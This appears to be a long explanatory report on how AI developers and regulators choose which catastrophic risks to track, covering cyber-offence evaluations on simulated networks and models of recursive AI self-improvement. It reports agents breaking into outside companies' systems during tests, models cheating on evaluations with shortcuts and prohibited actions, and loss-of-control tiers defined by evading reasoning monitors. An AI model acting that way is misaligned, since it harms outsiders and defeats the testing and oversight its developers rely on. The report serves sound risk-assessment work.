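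The changes OpenAI has described so far affect when safeguards apply more than which dangers it covers, and none would add or remove a column in the table. It wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It has also introduced security safeguards earlier in development and strengthened monitoring. In November, OpenAI described containing models in isolated environments during research, long before any release.

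### What the law adds

The EU Code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

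The law and company policies have different gaps. AI research is one of the three most common threat models in company policies, but neither the Code nor SB 53 names it as a separate risk. The Code requires signatories to address manipulation, which few company policies cover. California's SB 53 also treats cyber offence more narrowly than most companies do. Its definition would probably exclude an attack in which a criminal directs every step with a model's advice, because the model is not acting without oversight.

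Legal duties can lengthen a company's list, as OpenAI's two frameworks show. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside that framework, for example by restricting political campaigning and lobbying with its products. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published on 28 May 2026 to meet the European and Californian rules, covers all four risks in the EU Code and includes influence operations and election interference under harmful manipulation.

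OpenAI lists manipulation as a risk but has no test for it. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring a model after release may address such risks better than testing it beforehand. According to the text that METR quotes, the Code requires measurable tiers for each risk a signatory identifies, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI may have tiers it has not made public, because the published framework summarises a fuller document. But this is less likely given that the company says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess these risks.

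Nuclear weapons are outside the tracked categories of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's newer framework includes them under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, but OpenAI wrote the higher CBRN tiers around biological and chemical threats.

The legal framework made more difference to loss of control. The Preparedness Framework lists autonomous replication and undermining safeguards as topics for further research. In the newer document, a model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read the reasoning it writes out as it works. The third tier is for models that outperform the best human experts on most complex projects and can work on their own for long periods without being reliably detected. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory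 too, apart from the parts on self-improvement, but testers could at least start designing tests from them.

The legal definition also covers much smaller disasters, because California's financial threshold is at least two hundred times lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. An attack as damaging as NotPetya would exceed California's threshold tenfold, so it would qualify if an AI model carried it out on its own. But the damage has to come from a single incident, so a long series of small frauds would probably not qualify under SB 53, whatever the total loss. OpenAI's criteria similarly leave out harm that accumulates slowly.

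Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to take their commitments seriously, but it may also discourage them from writing precise ones or from listing a danger they don't yet know how to test for. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a separate document for legal purposes. Anthropic's is the *Frontier Compliance Framework* of December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues assessed its Responsible Scaling Policy instead because they found it more comprehensive.

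Governments also choose areas for their own testing. Britain's AISI has tested models on biology and cyber offence, among other areas. When the US Commerce Department turned its AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, it told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Those examples do not include AI research or manipulation, though the wording allows CAISI to test for them.

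### The list in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory has the broadest list in the table, with seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception and scheming, uncontrolled autonomous AI research, self-replication, and collusion. The laboratory also tests other organisations' models. For their February 2026 update, Liu and colleagues selected thirteen, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They also included models from MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which had promised to publish safety policies but had not done so, and from Alibaba, which had made no such promise.

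Liu and colleagues use "collusion" to mean several agents working together to obtain money or sensitive information illegally, using methods such as impersonation. This is close to the AI-enabled fraud that Karnofsky left off his list because banks could adapt to it. It is also narrower than the usual worry about collusion, which includes agents secretly cooperating against the people they are supposed to serve. The only organisation in the table that lists collusion separately left it out of its update, which retested five of the seven areas and also omitted biological and chemical risks.

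For AI research, companies are mainly concerned that models could speed up AI development by doing the work of expert researchers. In the Shanghai entry, Liu and colleagues concentrate instead on agents that change as they work. An agent that stores memories of past tasks may pick up unsafe shortcuts, and one that builds its own tools may create or reuse a malicious one. They call this "misevolution". A model could be far too weak to automate AI research and still have this problem.

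Also under AI research, the laboratory studied agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to see whether reading other agents' posts made them less safe. It concluded that this might not be the case. The study is about interaction among many agents, so the collusion column alone understates how much multi-agent testing the laboratory does.

### How developers justify what they leave out

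For SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management, Stelling and colleagues assessed the same twelve companies as METR. They used 65 criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scores 0% if it does not mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

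Four of the criteria bear directly on how companies draw up their lists. The table gives the scores of eight companies.

| Company | Covers the main known risks | Justifies what it leaves out | Searches for unknown risks before release | Watches for new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 0% | 5% |
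| Meta | 25% | 10% | 0% | 63% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 7% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 25% |

To score well on justifying its exclusions, a company has to support them with strong reasons, such as scientific literature, its own published threat modelling or the judgement of named outside experts. OpenAI did best because it publishes its criteria for deciding which risks to track. It got only half marks because, in the reviewers' view, it does not explain why the excluded categories fail to meet those criteria. That criticism does not apply equally to every exclusion, since OpenAI does give reasons for leaving out nuclear weapons. Five companies scored 0%: Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic and Naver.

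Cohere openly leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replication, on the grounds that studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Stating the reason lets readers dispute it. But immature research means that the size of a risk is unknown, which is a poor reason to conclude that it is small. The same reasoning could justify leaving out almost any new danger.

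The scores also depend on the reviewers' judgement. Under the published criterion, a company can score well without justifying any exclusions if it covers all the main risks and breaks loss of control into more specific risks. Stelling and colleagues credit Google DeepMind with covering all four main domains and going further than others on loss of control, yet give it only 10%. They may have wanted a more detailed breakdown, but the score still seems somewhat inconsistent with their praise. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third overall.

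Companies across the industry are weakest at searching for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies commit to open-ended red teaming before release, in which testers probe a model for dangers without a fixed list. They also checked whether companies state how much time, access and expertise the testers would have. No company scored above 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a process designed to find new kinds of danger.

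The reviewers assessed only the policies, so companies may do more than these scores suggest. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but the reviewers gave it no credit because they could not tell whether the practice had continued. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the scores do not reflect the 2026 rewrite.

Meta scored 63% for watching for new risks after release, by far the highest score on that criterion. Such monitoring suits harms that build up slowly, but it comes too late for dangers that appear before a model is released. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems. Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Cyber offence was already on OpenAI's list, but the company still did not ask early enough what a capable agent might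 do to outsiders during a test.

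## Why is cyber offence a priority?

Cyber offence means breaking into computer systems to steal information, spy on people or cause damage. Most AI developers put it on their lists of dangerous capabilities early because models seemed likely to become good at it soon and testers could measure their progress. They did so even though the evidence that it could cause a catastrophe was weaker than the evidence that biological weapons could. Models have since become good at cyber offence, as the Zero Energy result shows, but it is less certain how much harm they could do outside a test.

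### Four ways AI could make cyberattacks worse

A capable model could give unskilled attackers some of an expert's abilities. The attackers would need a model with weak or no safeguards, most likely an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, which users can access only through the developer. The open-weight models did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

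After releasing a model's weights, a developer can no longer monitor or ban users, or withdraw the model. Users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Open models are also cheaper to use. A long attack on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

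A model could also help a country with a modest cyber programme match the top intelligence services. Karnofsky made this one of his two cyber thresholds. He had in mind coordinated attacks on power and water plants, and large-scale theft of classified information. Such damage is hard to measure in money. When hackers stole records from the US government's Office of Personnel Management, the worst effect was arguably on American covert operations in China. In his limit evaluation, people like those who staff a mid-level state programme would use the model to attempt attacks as difficult as the best programmes' past operations, against organisations that had agreed to take part.

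Karnofsky's other cyber threshold is vulnerability discovery. The danger is that attackers find flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Some of the most valuable exploits work without the victim clicking on anything, and a state that had stolen a model could secretly stockpile them.

Stealing model weights is dangerous because it defeats many other safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about biological weapons and watch for suspicious users, but a thief with a copy of the weights can undo the training and avoid the monitoring. Karnofsky adds that stealing one generation of a model might make it easier to steal the next. By making such theft easier, better cyber capability could increase the danger from all of a model's other capabilities.

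In all four cases, a person or a state directs the attack. OpenAI now also prepares for the possibility that a model will cause cyber harm without a malicious user, as its agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026.

### Where OpenAI and Google set their thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that attackers could use in practice.

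A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI repeated in its August announcement about Astra. The first is that the model can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. A hardened system is one whose owner has strengthened its defences. The second is that the model can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

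Google DeepMind set a single cyber threshold in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025. A model reaches it if it helps attackers enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional expected harm.

OpenAI's wording describes what a model can do, so testers can check much of it by giving the model a protected system to attack. They still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection counts as "hardened". Google's wording describes the harm that would follow, which is closer to what matters but much harder to test, because testers also need to estimate who would use the model, how often, and how much damage they would do.

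### Why cyber offence suits agents and testers

Most of the work in a cyberattack happens on a computer, so an agent with a command line has the same basic tools as a remote human attacker. It doesn't need a laboratory, materials or someone to follow its advice. Testers can also build a realistic target without endangering anyone, provided they isolate it properly. In biology, testers have to use a harmless virus in place of the dangerous one and then argue that the two are similar enough.

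A program can usually check whether an attack succeeded. In the most common kind of test, the tester hides a short string of text, called a flag, in a system that the model should not be able to read. A model that returns the correct string has probably broken in. Testers can repeat this hundreds of times with little effort and compare models.

However, models sometimes get the flag in a way the tester did not intend. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one AISI study used shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions. ExploitGym, a benchmark with 869 challenges, therefore also requires an AI judge to confirm that the model used the intended vulnerability.

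Cyber capability also appears to improve along with coding skill. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, says in its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* that the two are probably strongly correlated. Finding a flaw in software requires understanding the code, and exploiting it usually requires writing some. Developers work hard to improve their models' coding because customers pay for it, so they are likely to make the models better at hacking too, whether or not they want to.

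Cyber offence ranked so high in 2024 partly because the capability seemed near and Karnofsky could describe a demanding test for it. Those are good reasons to start testing early, but they don't affect how much damage an attack would do. He thought the case for expecting serious damage was probably weaker for both of his cyber thresholds than for some of his others.

### From puzzles to simulated networks

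Early tests were mostly questions put to a chatbot. Testers then turned to capture-the-flag puzzles, which security professionals use for training and competitions. *Cybench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 of them from four competitions. Without hints, the best models of the time could solve only puzzles that the fastest human team had finished in 11 minutes or less, while the hardest puzzle took humans almost 25 hours. *3CB* (Anurin and colleagues, 2024) instead used a small set of original challenges chosen to cover different kinds of offensive skill. Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest.

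AISI has its own set of almost a hundred puzzles at four levels. The lowest level is for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the highest is for experts with at least ten years' experience. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with one to three years' experience. By the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were completing half of them.

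No model could complete an expert-level cyber task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%.

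AISI also uses these puzzles to estimate how fast models are improving. It estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. In a year, the tasks that models can complete would become almost three times as long at the earlier rate and almost six times as long at the later one.

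Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, but AISI could not say by how much. Its suite had only six tasks that take human experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because without the limit models succeeded too often for it to calculate a result. The task times are also uncertain, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert judgement for the rest. Leaving out any one model would have changed the February estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI's calculation from METR's data on software tasks gives a similar 4.2 months, which fits the idea that coding and hacking improve together.

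### The 32-step attack

Capture-the-flag puzzles usually test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers. *AgentCyberRange*, a benchmark published in June 2026, also uses ranges, arguing that a good test should show which parts of an attack an agent can and cannot carry out, as well as its final success rate.

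AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

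| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (2 of 10 in an earlier report) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
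| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A model that finishes a 32-step attack twice as often as another may be only slightly more reliable at each step. Suppose that a model has the same chance of completing each step, regardless of what happened before, and that one failure ends the attack. If it succeeds at 96% of steps, its chance of finishing is 0.96^32, or about 27%. At 98.4%, its chance of finishing rises to about 60%. These chances of finishing are close to the results for the two versions of Mythos Preview.

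Real attempts are less regular than this. At 96% per step, the average attempt would get through about 17.5 steps, but the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Many steps were probably easy for it, and a few hard ones stopped it. An agent can also retry a step until it runs out of tokens. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often.

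The Last Ones was also an easy target in some respects. The network was weakly defended, nobody was trying to stop the intruder, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company networks if someone gave it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The Zero Energy range was a harder target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found routes the range's designers had not intentionally created. AISI gave the agents only an objective. According to Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for each success, while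 GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of that time and money.

Besides the router error and the absence of human defenders, AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and did not depend on cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. But it may still be more secure than many real networks, according to Peter Haigh of the NCSC (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a human directing the agent could improve them.

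Active defenders are the most important thing missing from these ranges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes one way to add them, in which AI agents defend the network while another agent attacks it. The researchers compare the attacker's success with and without the defenders. AISI also plans to test models starting from outside the network and from inside it in the next version of Zero Energy.

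### How OpenAI came to rate Astra as Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, about seven months before it rated Astra as Critical.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company retired the capture-the-flag puzzles it had used for the High threshold because its models scored too well for the puzzles to distinguish between them. One replacement was ExploitBench, in which a model has to develop exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest level of reasoning effort.

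OpenAI suspected that this score was too high because Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set of tasks from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's score fell to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, but was still far above GPT-5.6 Sol's. While working on these tasks, Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in its exploits.

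OpenAI's own experts then set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but did not give it ideas or direct its research. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 subagents. It produced a working attack on the browser in 29 hours, but the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also took control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

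Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and a modern mobile phone. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra was barely better than Sol at avoiding detection (52% compared with 51%).

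This evidence only debatably meets the first Critical condition, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the success was against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may reasonably have treated a borderline result as Critical because a mistake could have been so harmful. The Zero Energy test later gave some evidence that the second condition was met, since the agents received only a goal and devised their own attack on a hardened network. However, the network was simulated and no one was defending it.

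Because of the rating, OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra in August and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. When it released Astra on 3 September, it also initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI also relies on separate systems that monitor what users ask and what the model does.

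These safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring of training and testing added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards can also mistake customers' legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when that work has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

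### What capability scores leave out

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda, 2025) argues that testers focus too much on what models can do, and that estimating risk also requires knowing whether attackers will adopt the models and how much damage this would cause. The paper applies this approach to models used as assistants on realistic cyber tasks. The models usually complied with requests, but their answers were only moderately accurate. The paper rates the risk from this use as moderate because attackers would gain little operational advantage. It recommends studying attackers' behaviour more realistically and including economic measures in tests.

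Their results on accuracy come from much weaker models, so we can infer little about Astra from them. They also recommended publishing costs, which testers have started to do. Running the model for a successful attack on Zero Energy costs $168, which is unlikely to deter a serious criminal.

Their broader criticism still applies. The Zero Energy results show what the Astra models can do alone, but AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. An attacker would also have to get into the network, avoid or outpace its security team, and get around the developer's safeguards and monitoring. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI itself lists these as barriers between a test result and a real attack. Irregular's finding on detection suggests that evading a security team may be one of the harder barriers.

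There is now some evidence that attackers are adopting AI. The Jakarta Post reported in December 2026 that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It did not say what the AI contributed or how much damage the attacks did. "AI-assisted" could describe an attacker who used a chatbot to improve an email or one who left an agent to run the whole operation. These cases are therefore good evidence that attackers use AI, but weak evidence about how much more harm they can do with it.

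### Whether defenders gain more

A model that finds vulnerabilities can help the people who fix them. Karnofsky thought AI might be at least as useful for defence as for attack, but he did not think this was assured, especially in the short run. He suggested that developers assess both effects closely before releasing a highly capable model widely.

Defenders have already benefited from these capabilities. OpenAI had Astra write reports and fixes for the flaws it found in the browser and the operating system, then sent the findings to the software's maintainers. Irregular is also reporting the flaws that Astra found during its tests. AISI noted in its work on doubling times that defenders had reported significant advances in using recent models to find vulnerabilities. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used such models to look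 for configuration mistakes in their own research platform.

But after defenders find a flaw, someone has to write a fix and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. An attacker can still use the flaw against any organisation that hasn't. This is why the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't scan, update or monitor properly. Hospitals and factories that depend on old equipment may find this advice very hard to follow, because AI can speed up the search for flaws much more easily than it can replace that equipment.

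Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting access to their most capable models, as OpenAI did with Astra. This head start can last roughly until open-weight models catch up. If they still trail by four to seven months, an open model could match Astra's cyber capability between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that the past gap cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the large improvements that closed models have made since April 2026. It is also tracking whether open models catch up, and in July it published a joint assessment of one with its American counterpart, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

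The restrictions that give defenders this time also make the model less useful to them. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more difficulty at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for defensive work. This is because a request to find a flaw often looks the same whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. Defenders outside programmes such as Daybreak Blue may have to wait for access, while attackers can use any available open model.

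## Why is autonomous AI research a priority?

Autonomous AI research means AI systems doing the work that produces better AI, from choosing ideas and writing code to running experiments and deciding what to try next. Unlike a cyberattack, this work does no direct damage, but developers test for it because of two independent arguments. The feedback-loop argument is that AI that improves AI would bring every other dangerous capability sooner and leave less time to prepare. The early-indicator argument is that models will probably learn to do AI research before other kinds of research, so their progress at it gives warning of what may follow.

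### What faster AI research would do to other risks

Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the top frontier research teams had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each. An AI that could do these people's work might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a frontier model can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies on the same chips.

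If these copies greatly sped up progress, a company that expected a year to prepare for its next generation of models might have only a few months. Models could become much better at helping with weapons or cyberattacks before testers had built harder tests. Karnofsky also expects that methods of building AI would change quickly, which could make models more likely to develop dangerous goals of their own. A lead of a few months could give one company or country far more capable AI than anyone else has, so rivals would have a strong reason to neglect safety or steal the leader's model weights.

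Many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking computer chips, or apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Forethought, a research organisation, points out that if better software alone produced rapid progress, a developer's models could become much more dangerous without crossing any limit on hardware.

Karnofsky puts a dollar figure on the damage from pandemics and large cyberattacks, but not on this damage. He calls the risks from rogue AI and from global imbalances of power "speculative and highly debatable". Compared with the arguments for testing biology or cyber offence, the feedback-loop argument therefore relies less on past disasters and more on whether the loop would be strong.

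The early-indicator argument would hold even if automated research soon ran out of easy improvements, because developers would still have trained their models for AI research first. Its weakness is that AI research requires several different skills. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities might improve quickly, because a program can check whether code runs faster, while models' judgement in messier work improves slowly. In that case, models might master parts of AI research many years before they could run a chemistry project, and the warning would come too early to be much use.

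### When the loop speeds up

Forethought illustrates the loop with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first researcher's first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, which is longer than the two months the first doubling took, and progress slows down. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but the loop accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

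The general version uses a number r, the returns to software research. Let A be the level of the software and E the total research effort so far. If A grows in proportion to E^r, then doubling A requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Once AI does the research, a doubled A also supplies twice as much effort per day. The time that each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is therefore:

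2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

"Doubling" the software means improving it enough to raise research output as much as running twice as many copies would. The table assumes the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 296 days |
| 1 | The same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
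| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | 121 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 30, 19, 12, 7, 5 | 73 days |

Even with r at 0.7, the software doubles in quality five times within a year, making it 32 times as good. Forethought thinks this may be roughly as fast as AI improves today from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. A loop that is slowing down could therefore still cause trouble, because the models could already do AI research when it began.

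With r at 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that the formula gives infinite capability after about 275 days. Some physical limit would stop the process first, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

### Estimates of r

Until AI takes over the research, r is the number of times software doubles each time human researchers' total effort doubles. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, used past data to estimate r for several fields. Its central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. The estimate Forethought considers most relevant, for image recognition, was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

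In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the image-recognition figure and adjust it five times to fit a future in which AI does all the research with a fixed supply of chips.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
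| Developers also improve models after the main training, for example with better prompts and tools | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for new algorithms on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Small changes to these steps can reverse the conclusion. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of software, but they found evidence for values from 1.7 to 2.5. If it were worth only 1.5, the same steps would give a final r of about 0.9, and the loop would slow down.

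They put r somewhere between 0.4 and 3.6 and give a probability of about 60% that progress will accelerate at first. But the 60% follows almost directly from the range, because about 58% of the range lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they use. The figure therefore expresses their uncertainty and is not a measurement.

In their full model, the loop changes the speed of progress more slowly in either direction, because a thousand researchers working at once get in each other's way and have to share the same chips for their experiments. At the median values, these two effects multiply the exponent in the formula by 0.3. Each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last if r is 1.2, and 1.09 times as long if r is 0.7.

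In Davidson and Houlden's model, most of the speed-up comes when AI first replaces human researchers. They imagine replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This would provide 900 times as much labour, but they estimate that software would improve only about eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. They assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so eight years of software improvement in one year would equal four years of overall progress, even without further acceleration. Allowing for their uncertainties, they give a 60% chance of more than three years of overall progress in under a year, and a 20% chance of more than ten.

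The speed of progress is a poor guide to whether AI self-improvement can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. The number can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and without models reaching any particular level of capability. Progress can also be very fast while the number is still below 1. A company that tracks only how fast its models improve could therefore miss the change or think it has happened when it hasn't.

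### How limits on computing power change the result

AI research requires both labour to come up with ideas and chips to test them. Economists ask whether the two are substitutes, so that more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, or complements, so that each is of little use without the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used variation in relative prices to study this question for AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

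The answer matters a great deal. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out a common economic formula in which a number ρ describes how well labour and computing power replace each other. If the two have equal weight, the formula is:

research input = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so computing power limits how fast software can improve. With ρ at −0.2, the limit is (½)^(−5), or 32 times the starting rate, even with an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers. That limit would prevent runaway growth, but a speed-up of about 30 times would still be far above any company's threshold. Epoch AI also warned that nobody had a good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other.

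r can fall below 1 even in a less extreme model. According to an automatically generated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), computing power may have about two thirds of the weight in AI research, with labour making up the rest. Automating the labour would then strengthen only that remaining third, which would cut r about threefold, to below 1.

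Some improvements may work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have made training 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats whether improvements depend on scale as a central disagreement. If automated researchers can find the most important improvements only by training huge models, a fixed supply of chips will limit their progress.

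Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that earlier forecasts of an intelligence explosion erred in both directions. Some underestimated how fast software had been improving, and correcting this makes an explosion more likely. They also ignored improvements that depend on scale, and accounting for these makes it less likely. Much of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms may have come from better training data.

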